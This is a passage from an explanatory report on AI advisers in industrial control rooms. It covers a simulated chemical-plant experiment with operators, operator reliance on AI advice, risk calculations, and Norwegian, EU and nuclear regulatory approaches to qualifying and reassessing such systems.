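A monitor could do harm even when it works perfectly. It flags data unlike those the AI learned from, and leaks above one gram per second are rare in those data. It would therefore tend to flag the forecast as uncertain in the most severe leaks. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to treat high uncertainty as a reason to act, and operators who do so are safer with the flag than without it. Others might take the flag to mean that the AI is malfunctioning and wait for it to recover. How operators respond depends on the wording of the message and on their training, as one would expect from the 2025 argument.

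The independence of the shutdown is also incomplete, since the AI uses copies of the readings from the shutdown's own sensors. Johnsrud and colleagues found that the gas detectors were the least reliable part of the shutdown they analysed. Suppose that half of the 0.01 comes from sensors that read too low, and that the AI gives no warning in those cases. The probability of an accident is then

0.005 + 0.995 × (1 − w × a) × 0.005

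If operators act correctly 80% of the time, this rises to 0.0064 for the basic design and 0.0061 for the safeguarded one, more than twice the earlier figures. Most of the difference between the designs disappears.

The guard could reduce the risk of an accident more than either reading of the event tree suggests, because it can detect sensors that have stopped responding before any hydrogen leaks. If it found half of the faulty sensors in time, the probability of an accident would fall from 0.0061 to 0.0036, a much larger reduction than the one from better warnings. This would require the guard's message to reach someone who can repair the sensor, and the company to hold off bunkering until the repair is done.

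## Comparison with people: four support designs in a simulated chemical plant

The comparison of the hydrogen designs depended on how operators respond to a warning, which nobody had measured. Researchers from universities in Turin and Dublin measured such responses in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde. They gave each of 92 people one of four support designs, one of which included AI advice, and recorded how they dealt with the same three faults. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and other papers by the same group analyse different parts of the data. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, cited earlier for the finding that situation awareness might fall with AI, also uses data from this experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

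### The plant, the faults and the four designs

The simulated plant turns methanol and air into formaldehyde. It has six sections and 80 alarms. The operator works with three screens: an overview in the middle, a detailed drawing of one section on the left, and the alarm list and other support on the right. Each participant faced three faults of increasing difficulty:

- In the pressure fault, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank stops working. A pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the operator has to let in nitrogen by hand. If the pressure drops too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture.
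- In the nitrogen fault, the tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a back-up, which starts slowly, and adjust the pump in the meantime.
- In the cooling fault, a temperature controller fails, the manual control for the cooling water does not work either, and alarms flood in. Only a field worker can repair the fault, so the control room operator has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

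The four designs were:

| Design | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked | All white | On paper | No |
| Ranked | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On paper | No |
| On-screen | Ranked | On screen | No |
| AI | Ranked | On screen | Yes |

Each design adds one feature to the previous one, so a difference between groups using consecutive designs should come from the added feature. This approach needs fewer participants, but it tests the AI only in a control room that already has ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The experiment therefore cannot show how AI alone would affect a plant with paper procedures.

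Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video, had 30 to 45 minutes of training and then dealt with the faults, always in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each.

The papers give inconsistent group sizes. Dividing 92 participants into four equal groups gives 23 per group, but one passage in the description of the experiment gives 20. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares the on-screen and AI designs and reports 47 participants, but its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. One person more or less would not change a large difference between groups, but could determine whether a borderline result is statistically significant.

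### How the AI chose its advice

The AI had two parts. One was an influence diagram, a network in which engineers had written down what they knew about the plant, including its physical equations, as causes and effects with probabilities. From the current readings, it calculates how likely each possible fault is. It also contains a value for every combination of an action and a fault, and it recommends the action with the highest expected value:

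EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is an action, h a possible fault, e the readings, U the value of taking the action if that fault is present, and P the probability of the fault given the readings. The sum runs over all possible faults. The experiment used a "dynamic" version, which repeats the network for successive moments so that earlier readings count too.

In an example with invented values, either the pressure control has failed or a sensor is faulty. Letting in nitrogen is worth 100 if the control has failed and −20 if the sensor is faulty. Waiting is worth −100 if the control has failed and 50 if the sensor is faulty. If the probability of a control failure in the diagram is 30%, letting in nitrogen has an expected value of 16 and waiting has one of 5. The AI would recommend nitrogen even though a faulty sensor is more likely according to the diagram. An operator who reads the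 recommendation as a diagnosis would wrongly conclude that the pressure control has probably failed.

The diagram sorts readings and settings into ranges, so it can recommend a range for a valve but not an exact position. The other part of the AI supplies the exact setting, using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The researchers trained a separate program for each kind of fault. Each program tried out settings in the simulator, received a larger penalty the further a reading strayed from its target, and gradually learned settings that kept the penalty low. If a program's setting falls outside the diagram's range, the operator sees only the range. This check can block an extreme setting, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagram provides both the diagnosis and the range.

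The screen showed participants the likely cause, a shortened procedure and the recommended setting, often before any alarm sounded. They pressed a button to acknowledge the advice and then carried it out themselves.

### What the measurements can and cannot show

The most direct measures come from the simulator's log. Reaction time runs from the start of the fault to the first control action, and recovery time runs until the low-pressure alarm clears. A design that shortens these times helps people act sooner, but this makes the plant safer only if the action is right and time is short. Outcome, the measure closest to the consequences in the risk triplet, is scored on a five-point scale, from a safe state through air in the tank and a plant shutdown to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor.

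Accuracy is the squared difference between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure, so a lower score is better. A participant who sensibly adapts the setting to the state of the plant can score worse than one who copies the procedure. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compare all four designs in *Managing the unexpected*. They replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which is a perfect score.

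They also report "overall performance". For the two tank faults, this measure groups participants by recovery time, rating the fastest quarter optimal, the next quarter good and everyone else poor. Improvements in both measures on these faults therefore count as a single result.

Participants rated their workload using NASA-TLX, a questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It measures how hard the work felt, so a low score could mean that the AI did the hard part or that the participant missed much of what was happening.

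The experiment had two measures of situation awareness. In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), people rate ten aspects of the situation afterwards, and the score is

SART = U − (D − S)

where U is understanding, D is the demand on the person's attention and S is the attention the person supplies. People who have misread a situation may still rate their understanding as high. The score also mixes awareness with workload. If U is 15, D is 12 and S is 16, the score is 19. A design that reduces D to 8 raises the score to 23, even though the participant understands no more than before.

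Abbas and colleagues print a different formula, D − S, which would make a low score good. This is probably a misprint, since they refer readers to the paper with the usual formula, but their finding on awareness depends partly on which formula they used.

In the other measure, the situation present assessment method (SPAM), an observer asks questions while the task continues and scores the answers from 1 to 5. The observer asked three questions per fault, about what participants had noticed, why it was happening and what would change next. This method does not rely on participants' opinions of their own awareness, but the groups got different questions. Participants without AI had to say which of two alarms they should check first and why, while those with AI had to say what the AI's advice was about. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental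 Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, add that the AI group got its first question as early as the second minute, while many others got theirs around the sixth. A lower score in the AI group could therefore mean a poorer grasp of the plant or simply less time to form one. Some participants also found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or had many alarms to handle.

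Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked and how wide their pupils were. A person can look at a reading without understanding it, and pupils widen with emotion and in dimmer light as well as with mental effort. A wristband measured pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. These change with stress, but researchers cannot tell from them whether the plant, the AI or the observer's questions caused it.

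### Faster with AI, except in the alarm flood

Amazu and colleagues (2025) compared each design with the one before it, using data from 87 participants. The table shows the main results. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the new feature had no effect.

| New feature | Pressure fault | Nitrogen fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
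| Ranked alarms | Fewer alarms (p = 0.033) | No significant difference | Fewer failures (p = 0.034), reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002) |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response (p = 0.029) | More even performance (p = 0.045) | No significant difference in failures (p = 0.555) or outcome (p = 0.664) |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery (p < 0.001), no difference in outcome | Faster reaction and recovery (p < 0.001), better outcome (p = 0.004) | No significant difference in failures (p = 0.176) or outcome (p = 0.276) |

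The AI made people much faster with both tank faults. In the alarm flood, where operators need help most, it made no clear difference. If anything, participants with AI lost control of the reactor sooner, though this result was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Only the colour ranking of the alarms, which needs no AI, was associated with fewer failures in the flood.

Some of these results are probably due to chance. Amazu and colleagues ran 96 tests, and at the usual 5% level about five would be significant even if no feature had any effect. A strict correction would accept only p-values below about 0.0005. The faster reaction and recovery with AI would still be significant. The better outcome in the nitrogen fault and the fewer failures with ranked alarms would not, so these two results are worth testing again but are not yet firm.

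The results for the cooling fault also do not show that AI makes no difference. If half of the participants failed without AI, groups of 21 would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI reduced the failure rate to about 11%. A much smaller improvement would still be useful to an operating company.

Abbas and colleagues averaged the results across the three faults and found nearly the same outcomes with and without AI. The average hides the possible benefit of AI in the nitrogen fault.

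A doctoral thesis from the same project compared paper and on-screen procedures. It concludes that paper made the work feel harder but led to better awareness and performance in the most complex scenario, while on-screen procedures led to more errors under stress. The comparison of the four designs does not support the conclusion about performance, because it found no significant difference in failures or outcome for the cooling fault. Paper may still lead to better performance, but this evidence would be a weak reason for a plant to go back to it.

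### Workload and awareness

According to Abbas and colleagues, participants with AI reported a lower workload than those with on-screen procedures alone, but scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. In the abstract and conclusion, however, they state that awareness increased. The results section deserves more weight because it contains the comparison itself, but the differences between the SPAM questions and the doubt about the SART formula leave the finding uncertain.

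If the usual SART formula applies, the fall in the score is hard to interpret. Lower demand should have raised the score, so the participants' understanding or the attention they supplied must have fallen by more than demand did. Less understanding would be dangerous, but supplying less attention could be a sensible response to an easier task.

Within the AI group, people who followed the recommended settings more closely recovered faster and had higher SPAM scores. This could mean that following the AI helps people understand the plant, or that capable participants do better at everything. The questions themselves may also explain part of the link with SPAM scores, because people who had read the advice carefully could more easily answer questions about it.

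Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for physiological signs of workload in 41 participants, 21 of whom had AI support. Pupils were significantly narrower with AI (p = 0.003), but pulse (p = 0.148), skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The paper's text on conductance contradicts its figures about which scenarios had the lower values.

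The average pulse was 72 to 74 beats a minute with AI and 80 to 83 without. Most of this gap must have been there at rest, because the analysis corrects for each person's resting pulse and its figures imply a remaining difference of only one or two beats. They also imply a difference of about a tenth of a millimetre in pupil size.

Even the pupil result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treats about 90 readings from 41 people as if each came from a different person. Readings from the same person tend to be alike, so they provide less independent evidence than readings from 90 separate people would. Narrower pupils are consistent with the lower workload reported in the questionnaires, but they could equally mean that operators had stopped thinking about the plant.

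### What the observers noticed

Amazu and colleagues also noted what participants did and which mistakes they made. These notes help to explain the averages, but they mostly refer to "some" or "several" participants and include few counts, so readers cannot tell how common each problem was.

Several participants did not notice the AI's advice straight away. Others followed it but skipped a crucial step and did not solve the problem. In the log, both would look like poor performance with AI, but the first calls for a more visible message and the second for a display that marks which steps the operator has completed.

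Many members of the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some used the AI only when they realised that they had no time to work through a procedure. Because the group included people who hardly used the AI, the experiment measured the effect of offering advice, which might differ from the effect of requiring operators to use it. Comparing users with non-users inside the group would not isolate the effect of using the AI, because people who turn to it when they are already late will tend to have slow times.

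Participants who tried to follow both the AI and the full procedure at once sometimes thought the two conflicted. The AI gave a shortened version of similar steps, fitted to the current situation, but the different wording and length confused these participants. They performed worse, trusted the AI less, and stopped using it. A test of the AI's accuracy would have missed this problem, though an STPA might have found it.

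In the cooling fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to do only that. If people in an alarm flood cannot follow correct advice from a supervisor, it is less surprising that correct advice on a screen made little difference. The on-screen advice was also hard to carry out. Abbas and colleagues show that the recommended cooling setting rose and fell in waves, so participants had to keep changing it while dealing with the other alarms. They suggest letting the AI make such adjustments itself once the operator agrees. That might work better, but the system would then be doing more than supporting decisions.

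One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a drawing of the plant. Both buttons were blue, although the designers had already changed the colour of the shutdown button after someone made the same mistake with an earlier version. For the tank faults, the outcome scale gives a manual emergency shutdown the same score as a shutdown caused by falling pressure. Such a slip would therefore look like a failure to handle the fault in the data, and better advice would not prevent it.

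Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator asks for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. This would give them practice in diagnosis. But the AI's clearest benefit was speed in the tank faults, where it could warn operators before the alarm, and an operator who does not know about a fault has no reason to ask. A designer could instead show the warning at once and the recommended action only when the operator asks for it.

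### Beyond one session with correct advice

Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's settings as optimal and judge members of the AI group partly by how closely they followed those settings. This was reasonable in a simulator where the researchers had chosen the faults and trained the AI for each one. But someone who accepts every suggestion without looking at the plant gets the best possible score, so the experiment cannot detect over-reliance and gives no estimate of W, the chance that an operator fails after wrong advice.

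The same simulator could be used to test whether operators notice wrong advice. The pressure fault and the nitrogen fault lead to the same low-pressure alarm but need different remedies. An experimenter could have the AI name one fault when the other has occurred, and count how many participants notice before the pressure reaches the shutdown limit. The wrong advice should follow a run of correct advice, as it would at work.

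Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators might respond differently from students. An operator who knows the plant may need the AI less and spot its mistakes more easily, but may also have firmer habits. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which a support system for nuclear plants reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, but its 32 participants were graduate students too. The faults also came in a fixed order, so participants had more practice and were more tired by the time they reached the cooling fault, and these effects cannot be separated from the difficulty of the fault.

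A single session also leaves open what happens after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide, just over half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with the way people change through repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators respond correctly to this share of faults:

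| Experience with the AI | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 88% |
| Using it after six months with it | 84% |
| Working without it after six months with it | 70% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from first use to regular use, here a loss of 4 points. The global effect is their sum, a gain of 4 points for regular users over people who never had the AI. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. It is a loss of 10 points here, the decline in skill that Bainbridge predicted.

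The formaldehyde experiment measured roughly the immediate effect, since participants had used the AI for about half an hour when the last fault began. With the invented figures, a company would see a gain of 8 points in such a trial but only 4 points in regular use. If the AI were unavailable for more than about 29% of faults, operators would do worse overall than if the company had never installed it.

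To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people at random to different schedules. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. A trial with six sessions has 12 such schedules, so it needs at least 12 people, and far more for precise results. Randomly switching the AI on or off for each decision would need fewer people, but it can bias the results, because the AI may already have influenced the people who make decisions without it.

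Their design assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on whether a colleague has the AI. In a control room they often do, because operators sit next to each other and talk. A company would have to assign whole crews, or introduce the AI at different dates in several similar plants, and treat each crew or plant as one participant. The design also assumes that the AI stays the same, so the supplier would have to hold back updates until the trial ended.

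## Deciding whether a system is acceptable, and checking it after it changes

After assessing an AI adviser and trying it with its crews, a company still has to decide whether the adviser is acceptable. Regulators use several kinds of criteria for this, and the same adviser can meet one and fail another. The decision may also not stay valid for long, because the supplier may change the model a month later.

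### Four kinds of criteria

The simplest criterion is a limit on the risk. Britain's HSE, for example, treats a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most a worker should face from the job. At the imaginary fuel terminal, the fire happens 0.0001 times a year, so even a worker who was certain to die in it would face a yearly risk of one in 10,000. If operators came to rely on AI warnings and missed twice as many leaks, that risk would rise to one in 5,000. The limit covers all the job's dangers combined, but the company could still meet it even if this fire became twice as likely.

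British law therefore also requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Norway's petroleum regulations similarly require companies to choose the solutions that give the best results, unless their cost is "significantly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. Havtil's letter to the industry, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), applies this rule to AI.

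Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better display would halve the frequency of the fire, which kills three people. Over 20 years, this would prevent 0.003 deaths on average. If the company values preventing a death at €3 million, the benefit is worth €9,000. If it is willing to spend ten times the benefit, it could justify spending €90,000 on the display. If the fire is really ten times as frequent as the analyst thinks, it could justify €900,000. The decision depends on a likelihood that nobody knows well. In such cases, the Norwegian rule requires companies that lack knowledge about a solution's effects to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. For an AI adviser, that could mean running it in the background for a year before operators see its advice.

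A company can avoid some of these calculations by showing that the new solution is no worse than the old one. Lootz and colleagues write that a Norwegian operating company has to document that a new solution such as AI achieves the same level of safety. The comparison has to cover each serious accident scenario separately, because a better average can hide a worse response in rare, dangerous disturbances.

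The existing control room may also be a poor standard. In January 2026 Havtil audited the control room of Equinor's Johan Sverdrup field in the North Sea. According to Havtil's *Equinor Johan Sverdrup control room* (2026), so many new alarms arrived, in both normal and critical situations, that operators could not process them in the time needed for safe operation. The audit was not about AI, but an AI alarm filter that slightly improved this control room would pass a "no worse" test and could still leave operators with too many alarms.

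The remaining criterion is demonstrated performance, and the nuclear industry has the most developed version. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing human factors work in nuclear plants, includes a step called integrated system validation. Crews who resemble the future users and did not design the control room work through scenarios in a realistic simulator, including normal operation, accidents and failures of instruments or displays. Evaluators set the pass criteria beforehand, then measure how the plant behaves, how well the crew performs its tasks, and the crew's situation awareness and workload. The company has to deal with the problems they find.

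A fair validation of an AI adviser would include wrong advice among the failures tested. Bye argues that companies should validate the total system with its users in the same way, whatever technology it contains. The Norwegian rule on new technology requires test criteria that represent real conditions of use, which Havtil interprets to include accidents and the interaction of people, AI and organisation.

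Validation can reveal a serious problem but can't demonstrate a very low failure rate. If ten crews each handled 12 scenarios without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence, even if all 120 trials were independent. A claim that operators fail once in 10,000 times still needs human reliability analysis to support it.

### From test accuracy to a failure rate

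Lootz and colleagues report that many of the models they come across may reach 70%, 80% or 90% accuracy in testing. Bye gives a failure rate of around one in a million for nuclear process control. The two figures measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that the models are wrong 100,000 times too often.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular set of test questions, and a harmless mistake counts as much as a dangerous one. A safety failure rate counts only failures that matter, usually per hour, per year or per occasion on which the system has to act. Bye does not give the unit. To get from accuracy to accidents, an assessor has to estimate what happens after a wrong answer:

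A = N × e × d × W × P

A is the number of accidents per year caused by wrong advice, and N is the number of times per year operators receive advice. The share of advice that is wrong is e, and the share of wrong advice that would be dangerous to follow is d. W is again the chance that an operator follows this dangerous advice and fails as a result, and P is the chance that the remaining protection then fails.

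Suppose that operators receive advice 100 times a year, that one wrong answer in 20 is dangerous, that they follow 40% of the dangerous ones, and that the emergency shutdown fails once in 100 demands. These invented numbers give:

| Accuracy | Accidents per year | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.006 | 0.0000007 |
| 80% | 0.004 | 0.0000005 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.0000002 |

All three advisers would meet a limit of one in a million per hour but exceed a limit of one in a million per year by a factor of thousands. With everything else unchanged, the adviser would have to be right 99.995% of the time to meet the yearly limit.

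The table also shows that the AI's accuracy provides much less protection than the shutdown. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% cuts accidents by a factor of three, while the shutdown cuts them by a factor of 100. Without the shutdown, the 90% accurate adviser would contribute to an accident every five years.

The assessor has to estimate W and P for the occasions when the advice is wrong. If the AI and the shutdown system share a faulty sensor, for example, averages over all occasions would be far too low. The formula also leaves out the accidents that good advice prevents, so the company would have to estimate those separately before deciding.

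### What Havtil expects and what it found

According to Lootz and colleagues, Havtil expects companies to assess risk across people, technology and organisation together, take responsibility for the risks of the systems they introduce, and involve and train their employees.

In audits and meetings, many experts and managers told Havtil's staff that an AI system would be safe because a human in the loop would notice any problem and step in. Havtil asked for assessments of whether people could do this, based on research into human abilities, and found that parts of the developer community hardly knew this research. Projects had not sufficiently assessed whether operators would trust the AI too much or too little, or how much work monitoring it would take. In terms of the formula, these companies assumed that W was low without measuring it.

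User representatives took part in some projects, but sometimes joined late or focused on normal operation rather than accidents. Projects often left out safety delegates, whom employees elect to represent them on safety matters, and made limited use of human factors experts. Some developers did not know that they had to qualify new technology, which means testing it against set criteria to show that it meets the requirements. These gaps, together with the habit of assessing one person and one AI system at a time, make it unlikely that a project would discover, for example, that two operators each assume the other has checked the AI's advice.

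Commercial pressure may explain part of this. The chief executive of a major operating company said in an interview that the biggest risk with AI was failing to use it. He also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers, because one AI agent could handle thousands of the fixed rules that programmers now write for individual barriers.

Havtil sent its letter to the companies in May 2025 because its information about AI was not always reaching the right people. The letter contains no new law. It goes through existing regulations and explains what they mean for AI:

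- AI that forms part of a safety barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability and independence as any other part.
- The screen must show the limits and uncertainty of the AI's results in a way that users easily understand, and must let them act quickly in critical situations.
- The company needs enough competent people to monitor the system at all times, and they need training and drills with it.
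- A maintenance programme must look for errors and biases in the model throughout its life.

This approach lets Havtil act without waiting for AI legislation, but it leaves companies to work out what is good enough. The letter does not specify, for instance, how often an operator may follow wrong advice. In Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*, director general Anne Myhrvold acknowledges that the regulations may lack references to suitable industry standards for AI.

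The problems continued after the letter. *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a February presentation (Lootz, 2026), again lists missing risk assessments, AI systems that companies had not qualified, somewhat unclear plans for maintaining models, and too little involvement of users and employees. It doesn't give the number of projects with each problem, so it can't show whether the problems had become less common.

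Havtil has also enforced the rule on new technology, though in drilling rather than in process control rooms. In 2022 it audited a rig that used Novos, an automated drilling control system. Havtil's *Equinor/KCA Deutag* lists seven breaches, including some in interface design, alarm handling and training. Havtil ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using the system.

Three years later, Equinor had started using Novos on several more rigs but still rated it "ready for first use" and had not changed the qualification since the audit. In *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025), Havtil calls this a serious breach and requires Equinor to complete the demonstration before extending the system to further rigs. Vår Energi received a similar order in February 2026, described in Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification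 of automated drilling operations* (2026). It must have its criteria and evidence ready before it uses its automated drilling systems at all.

Neither order describes these systems as AI, but the same rule applies to a control room adviser. The Novos case shows how a system can spread from one installation to others without any new evidence to support it.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers an adviser

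The European Union's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

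These requirements are sensible, but they don't include a test of whether oversight works. Operators could still follow 40% of a system's wrong advice even if its interface had a clear stop button and a warning about over-reliance. Stein's review suggests that a warning alone would do little to change this. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, point out that oversight also depends on staffing, responsibilities and work processes, which the supplier of an AI system cannot design into it.

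The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, the law postpones the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product.

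An AI adviser in a control room may never fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the high-risk category for infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A nuclear power station supplies electricity, but a chemical plant such as the one at Moerdijk is not on the list. Lootz and colleagues expected AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk because the Act covered energy production, transport and distribution. That reading seems too broad for an oil platform, though the list does include gas supply. AI at a plant outside these sectors could still qualify as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

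Even in a listed sector, the adviser falls under the rules only if it is a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this depends on the supplier's stated purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI meant solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate work does not fulfil a safety function. An alarm adviser sold to prevent explosions is therefore more likely to fall under the rules than the same software sold to reduce workload.

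The European Commission's draft guidelines are also restrictive. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, AI for critical infrastructure counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes functions that merely inform people. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway". A system that names a likely cause and leaves the rest to the operator would probably fall outside it.

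However, a supplier whose AI system recommends closing a particular valve should not assume that the system is exempt. According to the European Parliament's summary, AI that only assists users is exempt only if its failure poses no risk to health or safety, and a wrong diagnosis during an alarm flood can pose such a risk. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but Cuatrecasas notes that a system producing a specific recommendation does not qualify.

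Before the amendment, Ringstad and colleagues, safety specialists at Equinor, raised a more basic objection. They argued that the Act links risk to threats to societal and human values, which does not match how risk is understood in safety-critical systems, and that its coverage of energy infrastructure may be too narrow for major accidents. The first part is overstated, since the Act also aims to protect health and safety. But a company still can't use the Act's classification in place of a risk assessment, because the classification depends on a system's sector and purpose, while the risk of a major accident depends on scenarios and barriers. Two identical advisory systems in the same sector get the same classification even if one plant has an independent shutdown and the other relies entirely on its operators. The amendment strengthens the objection by giving more weight to the supplier's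 stated purpose.

### Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals rather than prescribing detailed designs, and expects a company to show that it has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. It published its approach to AI in April 2024, after a "sandbox" project in which specialists drew up example safety cases to find which parts were hard to justify. In September 2024 it issued a paper with the Canadian and American regulators on developing AI for nuclear use. In March 2026 Adelard still described the rules for AI as emerging.

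Adelard's own advice to ONR is stricter about AI systems that keep learning in operation. Such a system can change its behaviour, so a company would have to show that every possible change is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases, and most of its report assumes that the model stays fixed after training. Even a fixed model is hard to check for hazards, because nobody has fully specified what it should do and analysts have little to compare its behaviour against.

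The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 distinguishes levels of autonomy, from AI that assists human decisions to fully autonomous operation, and suggests that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. A control room adviser would be near the bottom of this scale. The scale is a reasonable starting point, but autonomy is a poor measure of danger when operators have little time and no other source of information.

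Specialists disagree about how much AI changes the regulator's task. A session at the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 proposed that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye rejects this and wants regulators and companies to define the boundaries first, such as what belongs to the control loop, and then set requirements for each area according to the risk. He also wants designers to work out the operator's role from the first day of a project, because they have often left it until the end.

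Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, write that automation and passive safety systems in new reactors fundamentally change what it means to operate a plant. This is compatible with Bye's view, since an operator's work can change completely while the acceptable risk of an accident stays the same. But it means that validating operators in a conventional control room would be weak evidence for a new one.

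### When an assessment expires

Conventional safety equipment ages, but its design does not usually change by itself. Lootz and colleagues contrast this with AI, which needs continuous monitoring because both the model and the data can change. In model drift, the AI becomes less accurate because the plant no longer resembles the data it learned from. A new catalyst, a different feedstock or a replaced sensor could cause this, even if the software has not changed since the acceptance test.

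The people using the system also change over time, checking the AI less and losing practice at working without it. Ringstad and colleagues therefore call for qualification that continues throughout the system's life.

A Norwegian rule on decisions offers a practical way to do this. Companies must state the assumptions behind a decision so that someone can follow them up. For the imaginary alarm adviser, one assumption would be that it is right 95% of the time, and another that operators follow no more than 40% of wrong diagnoses. The company can then work out which changes call each assumption into question:

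| Change | What may no longer hold | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates the model | How often the advice is right, and how the screen presents it | Replay recorded and simulated dangerous disturbances; repeat the operator trial if the advice looks different |
| Maintenance replaces or moves a sensor | The match between the plant and the training data | Compare the adviser's output before and after |
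| Company changes an emergency procedure | Agreement between advice and procedure | Go through the adviser's possible recommendations against the new text |
| Company reduces the crew | Time available to check the advice | Repeat the walk-through with the smaller crew |
| A year passes without a known error | How operators respond to wrong advice, and how they manage without AI | Simulator sessions with wrong advice and with the AI off |
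| The shutdown acts more often | The assumed number of demands | Review each demand for the adviser's part in it |

Accuracy in daily use is worth tracking, but it is a slow way to detect problems. If the adviser handles 100 disturbances a year and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the company needs about 150 disturbances, or a year and a half, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If five of the 100 are dangerous and accuracy in those falls from 60% to 40%, the same chance of detection requires about 37 dangerous disturbances, or more than seven years. These figures use a one-sided test at the 5% level and assume that someone establishes the right answer for each disturbance.

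Replaying a stored set of dangerous disturbances after every update is much faster. But the stored set describes the plant as it was, so the replay can show that a new model is worse than the old one, but not that either still fits the plant. The company therefore has to add new cases. It can only test updates it knows about, so the contract should require notice of each update and let the company refuse it until testing is complete.

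The AI Act already requires suppliers to repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. This covers changes to the AI, but not a crew's loss of skills. NUREG-0711 comes closer to what an adviser needs, because it calls for nuclear companies to monitor human performance after start-up and check that the validation's conclusions still hold.

Incident reports could show which assumptions fail in practice, but the petroleum industry has hardly any about AI. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* explains that nobody has set criteria for what counts as an AI incident. Without them, an investigator may record that an operator closed a valve too late and never ask what the AI adviser was displaying. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or grave disruption of infrastructure,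 but not near misses. A company would learn more by also recording each time an operator rejected dangerous advice, because these cases are more common than accidents and help to estimate W. It would have to do so without blaming anyone, or operators would stop reporting them.

A company may take years to fix a problem after inspectors find it. Havtil reported the poor follow-up of alarms at Johan Sverdrup in September 2023. Its inspectors found the problem again in January 2026, and Equinor has until 31 August 2027 to reduce the number of alarms, almost four years after the first report. Havtil gave the company eight weeks to introduce temporary measures.

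A company whose AI adviser fails a reassessment also needs a temporary measure. Switching the adviser off is safe only if the crew can still work without it. In the invented example of repeated use, operators with six months' experience of the AI responded correctly to 84% of faults with it and 70% without it. If an update reduced the first figure to 75%, the company would have reason to reject the update, but switching the AI off would lower it further, to 70%. Returning to the previous version would be better, but this is possible only if the supplier has kept that version available and it still fits the plant.
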